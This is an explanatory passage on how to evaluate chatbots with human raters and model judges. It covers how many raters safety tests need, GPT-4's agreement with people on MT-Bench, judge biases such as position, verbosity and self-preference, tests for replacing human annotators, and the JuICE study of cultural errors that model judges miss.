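$$\text{KL} = \sum_m P(m) \log \frac{P(m)}{Q(m)}$$

The KL divergence is 0.03 for model A and 0.50 for model B. If model B had given "unsure" no weight, its divergence would be infinite, however well it did on the other answers.

### More conversations or more raters?

A team that can afford 1,000 ratings could have one person rate each of 1,000 conversations, or a hundred people rate each of ten. If it only wants the average share of "unsafe" verdicts, and $K$ people each rate the same $N$ conversations, the variance of its estimate is roughly

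$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{conversations}}}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}}{K} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}{NK}$$

The first term comes from which conversations the team happened to pick, the second from how strict its raters happened to be, and the third from everything else. With $NK$ fixed at 1,000, the third term can't change, so the team has to balance the other two. If conversations and raters vary equally, the best choice is about $\sqrt{1000}$, or 32, of each.

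If every rating came from a different person, the second term would shrink to $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}/NK$. One rating per conversation would then be best, as it is for votes between two models.

To measure the range of opinion on a conversation, a team needs several raters for each one, however many conversations it has. With a single rater, the share who say "unsafe" can only be 0% or 100%.

Pandita and colleagues tested this trade-off by simulation. They fitted probability distributions to five datasets, including DICES-350, and generated human answers and the answers of two models. One model gave answers from the same distribution as the people, while the other's distribution was 30% noise. The researchers then looked for the smallest number of ratings that would reveal the difference at the 5% significance level, and for the number of raters per conversation that gave the clearest result:

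| Measure | Total ratings on DICES | Best number of raters per conversation | Conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Wins | 1,000 | 20 | 50 |
| Total variation | 500 | 80 | about 6 |
| KL divergence | 1,000 | 300 | about 3 |

Three or six conversations are too few to test a real chatbot's safety. They were enough here because the simulation made the worse model equally noisy on every conversation. A real model may handle insults well and medical questions badly, and six conversations could easily miss that. Pandita and colleagues didn't check their results by collecting new ratings. Their results also depend on the goal, since for total variation on DICES, seven raters per conversation gave the narrowest confidence interval.

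The same four researchers had already reported, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), that increasing the number of ratings per item to as many as 100 can make results more reproducible. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The two findings are compatible because the ranking study compared only one rating per document with two.

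### Tracking raters' habits

The simulation in *Forest vs Tree* treated every answer as independent, ignoring that a rater who is strict on one conversation may also be strict on the next. In May 2026, Pandita, Korn and colleagues dropped this assumption in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They sampled real ratings in two ways. They either picked raters separately for each conversation, or picked one set of raters and used their answers to every conversation, which preserved each person's habits.

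The table shows the best number of raters per item, again with 30% noise. The last column is for a dataset of social media comments rated for toxicity, where the same people rated comments in batches of 20.

| Measure | DICES, habits ignored | DICES, habits tracked | Toxicity, habits tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Recall | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| F1 | 40 | 40 | 1 |
| Precision | 1 | No significant result | 1 |
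| Mean absolute error | 40 | 100 | 20 |
| Jensen–Shannon distance | 40 | 100 | 10 |
| KL divergence | 100 | 100 | 40 |
| Wins | 100 | 100 | 4 |

Precision, recall and F1 use only the most common answers, as accuracy does, but calculate a score for each label before averaging. Mean absolute error is close to total variation, and Jensen–Shannon distance is related to KL divergence but is always finite.

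Tracking raters' habits raised the best number of raters on DICES from 40 to 100 for mean absolute error and Jensen–Shannon distance, but left it unchanged for most other measures. The researchers tried no more than 100 raters, so the true best number could be higher. Above ten raters, they tried only multiples of 20, so the figures are approximate.

Measures based on the most common answer need fewer raters, at least on the toxicity data. On DICES, accuracy needed 40 raters per conversation and 5,000 ratings in total, even when raters' habits were ignored, whereas *Forest vs Tree* had found one rater best. The numbers for toxicity may be low partly because that data had few raters per comment. Repeatedly sampling the same few people's answers adds no new opinions, and when the researchers cut DICES to five raters, its results looked more like those for toxicity.

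Korn and Welty (2026) summarize *Forest vs Tree* for Google in *Building better AI benchmarks*. They advise adding items to measure agreement with the majority and adding raters to measure the range of opinion. They say that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few and that reliable results often take more than ten. A safety test would also need enough conversations to cover the subjects on which a model might fail, which could require far more than 1,000 ratings.

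### Asking a model to answer as a group would

A model that could imitate each group would make large panels unnecessary. *SimBench* (2025), a test of how well models simulate people's answers, includes DICES-990, with raters grouped by country, age, gender and education. The human results are imprecise even with an average of 72 answers per question. If a group supplies 18 of those answers and is evenly split, the standard error of its share is 12 percentage points, so sampling error could make an accurate model seem wrong.

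In August 2026, Aquilina, Li and Lin tested imitation on a related task in *Whose Assessment of Distress?*. They took 1,198 posts from six Reddit communities, one each for men, women, non-binary people, veterans, mothers and fathers. For each post, about four members of the matching group and four outsiders judged whether the writer showed no distress, mild distress, or moderate or worse distress, and whether the writer was asking for support. The 321 raters came from Prolific. Only members knew which community a post came from, so the study can't separate the effects of identity and context.

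Members and outsiders saw distress at almost the same rate, in 77.2% and 77.1% of posts. They differed more on a smaller set of 240 posts that the researchers had chosen at random instead of searching for signs of distress. In that set, fathers saw distress in other fathers' posts more often than outsiders did. Veterans seemed less likely than outsiders to read a veteran's post as a request for support (63% against 86%), although this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests.

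The researchers then had nine versions of open models from three families rate the posts, with and without a prompt that described the writer's community and told the model to adopt its perspective. Without that prompt, the models tended to exaggerate distress. Olmo 3 rated it higher than the community did on 42% of posts and lower on 4%. Outsiders' combined labels were higher than the community's on 18% and lower on 19%, so the models weren't simply rating like outsiders.

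Describing the community to the models, sometimes with examples of its judgements, typically improved their F1 scores by 2 to 8 percentage points, though the largest model, Qwen3, gained almost nothing. With the description, the models exaggerated distress less but missed more of it. The description made the models less accurate overall on posts from the men's community, where the share rated too high fell from 27% to 24% but the share rated too low rose from 12% to 18%.

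These gains don't show that the models learned how the groups differ. The description lowered the rate of exaggeration for all six communities, and a general instruction to be less alarmed might have done the same. A better test would be to tell a model to judge posts as a veteran and then as a civilian, and check whether its answers change in the right direction on the posts where the two groups disagree.

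Some models matched a community's labels about as well as its own members did. The median member had an F1 score of 0.57 against the other members' combined label, while Qwen3's reasoning version scored 0.61 without a description and 0.62 with one. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 scored between 0.57 and 0.62, but Aquilina and colleagues tested these three only without a description. Claude Opus 4 was the only one of the three that tended to underestimate distress, rating it too low on 34% of posts and too high on 10%. A service that used it to find people in distress would need to check the posts it did not flag.

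## MT-Bench and the case for replacing people with a model judge

Most developers who use a model judge want it to agree with people in general, not to grade as a veteran or a father would. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 already did agree with people in general. When GPT-4 and a person each picked a winner between two chatbots' answers, they agreed 85% of the time, compared with 81% for two people. Zheng and colleagues concluded that a model could stand in for human graders, and later studies of model judges routinely cite this result.

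### How GPT-4 matched 58 graders

Each of MT-Bench's 80 questions has a follow-up. One question asks for a travel blog post about Hawaii, and the follow-up asks the chatbot to rewrite it with every sentence starting with the letter A. The researchers collected answers from six models, ranging from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, a model with no chat training. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, each compared pairs of answers on at least 20 questions, casting about 3,000 votes in total. The researchers counted them as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers, but the questions covered subjects from maths to roleplay, and few people are experts in all of them.

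GPT-4 judged every pair twice, with the answers in both orders. If it picked the same answer both times, that answer won. If its verdict changed, the researchers recorded a tie. They defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen graders give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. These are the results for the first question of each conversation:

| | Ties included | Ties left out |
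|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a person | 66% | 85% |
| Two people | 63% | 81% |
| Two graders choosing at random | 33% | 50% |

The well-known 85% agreement between GPT-4 and human voters leaves out ties. In 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between a GPT-4 verdict and a human vote, both picked a winner, and they agreed 85% of the time. In the other 484, at least one declared a tie, and they agreed only about a third of the time. Leaving out ties therefore removes most of the hard cases. It also makes chance agreement more likely, but this explains only part of the higher figure. When agreement is corrected for chance with the formula used in Cohen's kappa, leaving out ties still raises it from 0.49 to 0.70.

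Leaving out ties also hides inconsistent judging, because a verdict that changes with the order of the answers counts as a tie. In a sample of 3,000 Chatbot Arena votes, Claude-v1 agreed with voters 53% of the time when ties were counted and 84% when they were left out. GPT-4's figures were 64% and 87%. Without ties, Claude-v1 looks almost as good as GPT-4, but it gave far fewer usable verdicts.

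GPT-4's lead over the human graders is too small to mean much. On the follow-up questions, with ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 67% of the time.

The agreement between two people isn't an upper limit for a judge either. Suppose each person picks the majority's favourite with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two people then agree with probability

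$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which is 81% when $p$ is about 0.89. A judge that always picked the majority's favourite would agree with a single person 89% of the time. On this simple assumption, GPT-4 did better than a typical grader but worse than a perfect predictor of the majority.

Agreement between GPT-4 and people also depended on which models were compared, ranging from about 70% for evenly matched models to nearly 100% for very unequal ones. A developer who compares a model with its previous version should expect agreement closer to 70%.

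When a grader's vote differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the grader GPT-4's judgement. Graders called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. These figures don't show whether the changed votes were better. GPT-4 may have noticed something the graders had missed, or a fluent explanation may have persuaded them to accept a wrong verdict.

### Position, length and self-preference

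The same paper described the main biases of model judges.

**Position bias** is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears. To measure it, the researchers had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked three model judges to compare the two answers in both orders. This was a hard test because the two answers were often about equally good. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, GPT-3.5 46% and Claude-v1 24%. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer in 75% of cases. When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude-v1 gave the same verdict in both orders 56% of the time, so part of its bias was a preference for the name "Assistant A".

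**Verbosity bias** is a preference for long answers even when the extra length adds nothing. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that every point in the list appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred 21 of the 23 padded answers over the originals, and GPT-4 preferred two.

**Self-preference**, which the paper calls self-enhancement bias, is a model judge's tendency to favour its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 didn't favour itself. The researchers said they had too little data to tell whether the bias was real.

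In 14 of 20 tests, GPT-4 also accepted wrong answers to maths problems that it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem before grading reduced this to six, although it often copied mistakes from the answers it was grading. Giving it a reference solution that it had written in a separate conversation reduced the failures to three.

The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair in both orders, which doubles the cost. Randomizing the order is cheaper and balances out the bias over many comparisons, but any single verdict may still be due to position. Adding three example judgements to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. The researchers warned that a more consistent judge might not be more accurate.

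All of these figures describe models from 2023, and the newer evidence is patchy. Many recent judges score answers one at a time, which rules out position bias. But GPT-4o still sometimes changed its verdict on pairs of answers from CrowdRAG-25 when their order was reversed.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined self-preference in two model families that had both written and judged health advice. Neither family rated its own answers differently from how other judges rated them. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (Tiwari, 2026) examined length and found almost no correlation between two small judges' scores and the number of characters in an answer. But half of those answers had 77 characters or fewer, so the judges had little padding to reward.

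### Twenty datasets instead of one

Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, tested 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets that people had already graded. The researchers used Cohen's kappa for labels and Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings, for scores. Where they had several ratings per item, they also calculated how well a single person matched the combined human label. These are some of the results for GPT-4o, one of the best judges:

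| What people graded | Measure | GPT-4o | One person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual consistency of summaries (QAGS) | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Recipes written by models | Correlation | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| English-to-German translations, 2020 | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.81 |
| Replies in conversations (Topical Chat), yes-or-no questions | Kappa | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| Safety of conversations (DICES-350, crowd) | Kappa | −0.22 | 0.32 |

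GPT-4o would have seemed better than a person to a developer who tested it only on recipes, and useless to one who tested it only on chat replies. Its average kappa was 0.28 and its average correlation 0.50. No model was best at everything, and asking the models to reason step by step didn't reliably help.

On the DICES conversations, GPT-4o agreed with the raters less often than chance would predict. The researchers partly attribute this to safety training, which makes models refuse to answer some such questions. But they replaced unusable answers with random labels, which should pull kappa towards zero, not below it.

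In JUDGE-BENCH, every model compared matched non-experts' scores better than experts'. In SummEval, the opposite happened. Both findings can be true, because JUDGE-BENCH compares experts on some tasks with non-experts on others, while SummEval's two panels graded the same summaries. A model judge could match experts less well in JUDGE-BENCH simply because researchers hire experts for harder tasks.

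### A test for replacing people

An average agreement figure doesn't tell a developer whether a judge is good enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a procedure that ends in a yes or a no:

1. At least three people label a random sample of 50 to 100 items, and the model judge labels the same items.
2. The researchers set one person aside, say Dora. For each item, they calculate how well the judge's label matches the other people's labels, and how well Dora's does. For categories, this is the share of the others who gave the same label. For scores, it depends on the distance from the others' scores.
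3. They count the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as Dora, $\rho_{\text{judge}}$, and the share on which Dora does at least as well as the judge, $\rho_{\text{Dora}}$. Items on which the two do equally well count towards both.
4. They subtract an allowance $\varepsilon$ from Dora's share, because hiring her costs more than running the judge, and use a t-test to check whether $\rho_{\text{judge}} > \rho_{\text{Dora}} - \varepsilon$. If it is, the judge beats Dora.
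5. They repeat this with each of the other people set aside and correct for having run several tests. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the people.

Suppose there are 100 items. The judge matches the others better than Dora on 15, Dora matches them better on 22, and they do equally well on 63. The judge's share is 78% and Dora's is 85%, a gap of 0.07. The differences between items have a standard deviation of about 0.61. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the people are experts, which gives

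$$t = \frac{0.07 - 0.20}{0.61/\sqrt{100}} \approx -2.1$$

That is low enough for the judge to beat Dora, at least before the correction for several tests. With the allowance of 0.1 they suggest for crowd workers, $t$ is −0.5 and the judge loses. A judge can therefore beat someone who labels better than it does, and passing the test means the judge is good enough for the price. The allowance is a choice about money, so a team should set it before seeing the results.

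The researchers tried six models from 2024 as judges on ten datasets. At least one model passed with some version of the prompt on every dataset except MT-Bench. GPT-4o came closest there, beating 40% of the people on average with a prompt that asked it to reason first.

This doesn't show that GPT-4o judged MT-Bench worse than the graders did. It matched the majority's verdict 68% of the time, while two graders agreed with each other 66% of the time. But there were only three graders, and about two of them labelled each item, so setting one aside usually left a single vote to compare GPT-4o with. When graders disagree this often, a good judge can easily fail the test. The dataset originally used to argue for model judges is therefore too noisy to justify them by this stricter test.

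Calderon and colleagues also proved that when the labels are categories, the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's label. A judge that ignores the minority would therefore get a perfect score even on a safety question where the minority has good reason to object. For subjective tasks, they suggest a modified version of the test.

### Judges that agree with themselves and each other

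A team without human labels may want to check whether its judge gives the same score twice. Tiwari had two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, score 300 answers on a scale of 0 to 100, three times each. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. Nine people also scored them.

| | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the same score all three times | 97.3% | 92.3% |
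| Correlation with people's average score | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average amount above people's score | 23.0 points | 9.5 points |

The more consistent judge was less accurate. Consistent scores are little evidence of accuracy, since developers can make a model's output almost identical every time by turning down its randomness. The two judges also correlated more with each other (0.53) than with people.

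The experiment is small, and its nine human raters agreed surprisingly closely, with an average pairwise correlation of 0.97, far higher than among SummEval's experts. Stronger model judges would probably have done better on these answers, but their scores would still need to be checked against people's.

Agreement between different judges is more convincing than a judge's agreement with itself, but judges may also share the same mistakes. Mukherjee and colleagues tested this with 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, scored every answer. The table shows the average correlation between two graders:

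| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the language is acceptable | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Whether the answer contains hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Whether the answer does what the task required | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two criteria, the model judges agreed with each other about as much as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of the level among people. On the third criterion, it was 88%. A team that looked only at the judges' agreement with each other, in the first column, would have missed these gaps.

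The researchers describe the first two criteria as subjective and the third as objective, because graders can verify whether an answer meets the task's requirements. Calling hallucinations subjective is odd, since whether an answer has made something up is mostly a question of fact. How easily a grader can check the answer from the text alone may matter more than whether the criterion is subjective. The study can't settle this because it has only one objective criterion.

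Averaging several model judges helped more than the researchers' summary suggests. They compared each average with the mean score of two people, then compared a third person's scores with the same mean. When the angles they report are converted to correlations, the correlation for hallucinations rises from about 0.29 with one judge to 0.41 with five, close to the third person's 0.44. For language, it rises from 0.25 to 0.38, compared with 0.43 for the third person. They estimate that even an unlimited number of these judges would fall slightly short of the third person on both measures. However, this compares a panel of judges with one person, and a panel of people would also have done better than one person.

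The way researchers compare a model judge with people can determine which appears better. On the third criterion, a judge's correlation was 0.42 with one person but 0.52 with the average of all three, because averaging removes some of the noise in human scores. The correlation between two people was 0.47, so anyone who compared it with the 0.52 would conclude that the judge was better than a person.

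In a second dataset, of health advice in three Indian languages, 14 model judges compared pairs of answers. Their average kappa was 0.45 with each other and 0.13 with people. The human labels came from a single merged pool, so nobody can tell how much of the gap is due to disagreement among the people.

### The judge that preferred 59 of 60 stories

A model judge can fail on new material even after it has passed a check against human judgments. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) tested whether readers prefer short stories by reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem before answering. It used 20 story prompts and three pairs of models to produce 60 pairs of stories. Seven students of English and psychology read every pair without knowing which model wrote which story, and had to pick a favourite from each.

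The judge scored each story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average won. For each quality, the researchers chose whichever model and prompt best matched human ratings of 97 older stories. The finished judge's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with those ratings. The researchers acknowledge that this figure is probably too high, because they used the same stories to choose the models and prompts and to measure the correlation.

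| Reasoning model and its rival | People's votes for the reasoning model | Pairs in which the judge preferred it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% |
| GPT-5 with more reasoning and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% |
| All pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% |

The last row exaggerates the mismatch because it compares single votes with one verdict per pair. If 60% of readers preferred GPT-5's story in every pair, a judge that predicted the majority perfectly would choose GPT-5 every time. The results for GPT-5 could therefore come from a judge that predicts the majority correctly but doesn't show how narrow it is. That can't explain the DeepSeek results. Readers leaned slightly towards V3, though not significantly, while the judge chose R1 in 19 of 20 pairs and matched people's overall preference in only 30% of the pairs.

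The older stories came from people on Reddit and from models of very different quality, so many of the differences were obvious. The new pairs were much closer in quality. GPT-4's agreement with people on MT-Bench also fell when the models were evenly matched.

The readers hardly agreed with each other either. Two of them picked the same favourite 51.9% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The researchers argue that the readers had different tastes and weren't just careless. Most readers' overall choices closely followed their choices on at least one quality, and all seven agreed on three pairs where the difference was clear. But the fastest reader spent a median of only 108 seconds per pair of stories. Whatever the reason, a judge had little consensus to match, and for many pairs the right result was that readers were split.

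It isn't clear which features of the stories affected the judge's scores. Stories with shorter sentences got higher scores, with a correlation of −0.70 between sentence length and engagement. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. But the two DeepSeek models wrote sentences of similar length, so sentence length can't explain why the judge preferred R1.

### The right order and the wrong distances

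The judge in the story study scored the reasoning models an average of 0.41 points higher on its five-point scale. Because this small advantage appeared in almost every pair, the reasoning models won 98% of the pairs once a program turned the scores into winners.

Correlation has a related weakness, because it ignores the size of differences. Suppose people give three versions of a cooking assistant average scores of 3.4, 3.5 and 3.6, and a judge gives them 2.5, 3.5 and 4.5. The correlation is a perfect 1, but the judge exaggerates every difference tenfold. A developer would think the third version was a huge improvement when users would barely notice it. To find out, the developer can fit a line that predicts people's scores from the judge's:

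$$\text{people's score} = a + b \times \text{judge's score}$$

Here $b$ is 0.1, so a one-point gap in the judge's scores corresponds to a gap of a tenth of a point in human scores. With a real judge, random errors also lower $b$, and the developer needs enough human scores to estimate $b$ well.

In practice, model judges' scores can vary too little or too much. When Mukherjee and colleagues tested judges on one set of health answers, the typical untrained judge's scores varied less than half as much as people's. After training on human ratings, some judges' scores for accuracy varied about 2.2 times as much as people's. Training hardly improved how well the judges' scores followed people's.

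Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, compared three ways of training a model to write more varied stories. Their automatic measure, which relies partly on a model judge, and three human graders put the methods in the same order:

| Training method | Automatic diversity score (0–1) | People's diversity score (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| DivLM, the researchers' own | 0.71 | 3.87 |
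| DDPO | 0.64 | 2.95 |
| DQO | 0.38 | 2.82 |

DDPO scored nearly as well as DivLM on the automatic measure, but people rated it hardly better than DQO. The researchers suggest that people don't give much credit for variety when the stories are bad, as DDPO's were.

A judge's scores can also correlate fairly well with people's and still be far from them. When Calderon and colleagues tested judges on SummEval, GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.54 with the experts and a small Mistral model only 0.12. Yet on 62% of items, Mistral's scores were at least as close to the other experts' scores as a single expert's were, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. Adding four scored examples to the prompt raised GPT-4o's percentage to 74%, probably by showing it how the experts used the scale.

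### Where judges keep up with people

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also had a model judge label each story's genre, tone and style. It agreed with people on 89.9% of labels, while people agreed with each other on 91.6%. The judge did much better than in the other story study, but the task was much easier, because readers can usually agree that a story is a sombre fantasy even when they can't agree on which of two stories is more moving.

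Model judges also did well when they had an answer key. In *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026), native speakers graded models' answers to riddles from 57 communities, and two people independently graded about 4,000 of the answers. The two people agreed on whether an answer was correct with a kappa of 0.80. Two model judges, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, agreed with the human graders with kappas of 0.79 to 0.81.

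The judges still made systematic mistakes. They rejected 25% to 29% of the answers that native speakers had accepted as valid alternatives to the key, compared with about 5% of other correct answers. They were also lenient with the strongest models. Both judges accepted 9.0% of the Gemini 3.1 Pro answers that people had rejected, and 6.9% of the rejected GPT-5.5 answers. Strong models' wrong answers may be more plausible, but this leniency still inflates the scores of the models at the top of a ranking.

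About two-thirds of the judges' errors were the same. If two judges are each wrong on 10% of items and err independently, both will be wrong on 1%. If they share two-thirds of their errors, both will be wrong on nearly 7%, and the second judge will catch only a third of the first one's mistakes. Crowd workers who consult the same chatbot cause the same problem.

The most favourable evidence comes from political science. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated text-labelling tasks from 14 published studies, with 100 texts from each. The three researchers, 13 models and 165 crowd workers labelled the texts independently, using the same written rules. All but one older model agreed with the researchers about as much as the researchers agreed with each other. The crowd workers agreed with the researchers much less.

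The models also disagreed with each other mainly on texts that divided the researchers, and clearer rules increased agreement among both people and models. Nakamura and colleagues argue that a model's label isn't necessarily wrong when it differs from a person's, because the text or the rules may be ambiguous.

The argument is convincing for tasks that apply a written definition to a text, but it doesn't show that models can judge which of two answers is more helpful. The researchers also served as the human standard in their own experiment. They drafted most of the rules with help from GPT-5.5, which may have made the rules easier for models to follow, but they got similar results on three studies with detailed original rules.

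They recommend that people review the texts on which models disagree, and the riddle data support this. People disagreed about whether an answer was correct in 27% of cases where the two judges disagreed, and in only about 3% where the judges agreed. But if both judges accept the same wrong answer, nobody will review it. A team that follows this advice should also have people check a random sample of the items on which its judges agree.

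## Cultural errors that native speakers see and model judges miss

Model judges nearly match people when they grade riddles with an answer key, but nobody can write a key that covers every way an answer might seem wrong to a local reader. Suppose a chatbot writes a story set in Bangladesh in which the main character goes to a coffee shop. Bangladesh has coffee shops, so this detail isn't false, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall. *JuICE* (2026), a dataset from researchers in South Korea and Indonesia and at Google, tests whether model judges notice errors like this.

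The researchers had three models answer everyday requests for stories, creative ideas and practical advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. The models answered in English for all four countries, and also in Korean, Indonesian and Bengali. They produced 150 answers for each combination of country and language, or 1,050 in total. Another model then corrected the grammar so that small grammatical errors wouldn't dominate the results.

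The 44 raters were native speakers who had spent at least half their lives in the country they judged. Two of them read each answer independently, marked the words that seemed wrong and explained why. Two model judges, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same. Each person then checked the other's marks, and both checked the models'. An error stayed in the dataset only if both people accepted it, which left 7,470 errors.

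### Thin and thick errors

A **thin** error breaks a rule of the language or gets a fact wrong, so someone could catch it by looking up the rule or fact, while a **thick** error depends on what something suggests to local people, whether it fits its setting, or what the writer left out.

| Type | Category | What the model wrote | The objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thin | Explicit language error | "Kacang kedelai" for soy milk | It means soybeans |
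| Thin | Inaccuracy | A degree in environmental science at an Indonesian university | The university has no such degree |
| Thick | Implicit language error | "Nailed It!" on a product for Korean students taking exams | Koreans would use a Korean phrase |
| Thick | Incoherence | Black garlic in Korean truffles and ice cream | The ingredients are real but don't go together |
| Thick | Specificity | Indonesia requires modest dress only at religious sites | People expect it in malls and markets too |
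| Thick | Connotation | The scent of jasmine as a sign of peace in Indonesia | It suggests funerals and spirits |
| Thick | Missing context | A list of Indonesia's minority religions | It leaves out Catholicism and Confucianism |

The line between thin and thick errors isn't sharp. Anyone can look up which religions Indonesia recognises, and a single bakery selling black garlic ice cream would make the dessert claim true. Two people who sorted the same errors into categories agreed with a kappa of only 0.59. Some thick errors also have little to do with culture. For example, one American rater objected to the word "solvency" as too formal for a story about a parent with two jobs.

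### Precision, recall and F1

The researchers asked ten models to mark the errors in each answer and compared their marks with those in the dataset. A mark counted as correct if the words it shared with a known error made up more than a fifth of all the words in the two spans combined. If people marked three words and a judge marked the 20-word sentence containing them, the overlap would be 15% and the judge's mark would not count.

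**Precision** is the share of a judge's marks that are real errors, and **recall** is the share of real errors that it marks. A judge can easily do well on one of them alone. If an answer contains ten errors and a cautious judge marks just one, correctly, its precision is 100% and its recall 10%. The ordinary average of the two is 55%, which looks respectable. **F1** is a stricter kind of average that stays low unless both are high:

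$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

For the cautious judge, it is 0.18. The results on JuICE were:

| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.44 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
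| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.31 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.28 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.25 |

Even the best judge missed nearly half of the errors, and more than half of its marks matched no error in the dataset. No judge had a recall above 0.48 on the errors that people had found.

The judges with the six highest F1 scores did best on thin errors:

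| Category | Recall, lowest to highest of the six |
|---|---|
| Explicit language error | 0.36–0.72 |
| Inaccuracy | 0.38–0.69 |
| Connotation | 0.25–0.55 |
| Specificity | 0.28–0.47 |
| Missing context | 0.19–0.31 |

Missing context is hard to test by marking words, because the error is an omission. One grader might mark the last item in an incomplete list, and another might mark the sentence that introduces it. But model judges also did badly when the researchers gave them one sentence at a time and asked only whether it contained an error, with recall on missing context between 0.10 and 0.31.

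The average gap between thin and thick errors is smaller than these ranges suggest. Across all 14 models, recall was 3 to 10 percentage points lower for thick errors than for thin ones, depending on the country and language. The weaker judges narrowed the gap because they missed so many errors of both kinds. The 14 included four models built for Korean or Southeast Asian languages, which did no better than the best general ones.

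The average F1 was lowest for the American answers (0.21) and highest for the Bengali ones (0.42), but this doesn't mean that models understand Bangladesh better than the United States. The Bengali answers contained nearly 12 errors each, many of them plain language mistakes, while the American answers had about four, half of them thick. Even a judge marking words at random would hit more errors in the Bengali answers.

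### How 85% accuracy can hide a poor judge

In the sentence test, Claude Opus 4.7 gave the right verdict on 85% of sentences but caught only 24% of the faulty ones. Its figures imply that about 18% of all sentences were faulty. For every 1,000 sentences, its verdicts would be:

| | Judge says "faulty" | Judge says "fine" |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty sentences (183) | 44 | 139 |
| Sound sentences (817) | 13 | 804 |

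This judge is right about 44 + 804 = 848 of the sentences, an accuracy of 85%. A program that called every sentence fine would be right about 817, an accuracy of 82%, and would catch no errors. Gemini 3.1 Pro also had an accuracy of 85%, but it caught 53% of the faulty sentences. A team comparing the two judges by accuracy would have thought them equally good.

Claude was cautious about flagging sentences, and 77% of those it flagged were faulty. A developer could therefore use it to collect examples of bad sentences, but not to confirm that an answer is free of errors.

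### Looking things up and giving better instructions

The researchers tried a fact-checking method that tests whether an answer fits a documented custom, but it missed many errors. It accepted the claim about black garlic, for example, because garlic bread in South Korea is often sweet. The 98 answers that passed averaged 6.1 errors each, compared with 8.6 for the 112 that failed.

They also tried splitting the answers into separate claims and checking each one online, which gave an F1 of 0.20 with Wikipedia and 0.12 with Google Search. Wikipedia lacked evidence for many ordinary details of local life, while Google results seemed to support almost any claim. One answer used *han*, a Korean idea of shared grief and sorrow, as if it meant only mourning the dead. A search confirmed that *han* means grief, but Korean raters knew that it is much broader. The comparison is somewhat unfair to fact-checking,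 though, because the dataset includes language errors that no fact-check would catch.

When the researchers added category definitions and examples to Gemma 4's instructions, its recall rose from 0.34 to 0.39, but its precision fell from 0.60 to 0.52. F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.44, less than it typically varied between runs. Giving Gemma only examples of thin errors lowered its recall in four of the five thick categories.

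With the same kind of guidance, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall on thick cultural errors rose by 12 percentage points, while its overall F1 fell by 0.01. The guidance could still be worth using if native speakers will check every mark, because a person can quickly dismiss a false alarm but may never see an error that the judge left unmarked.

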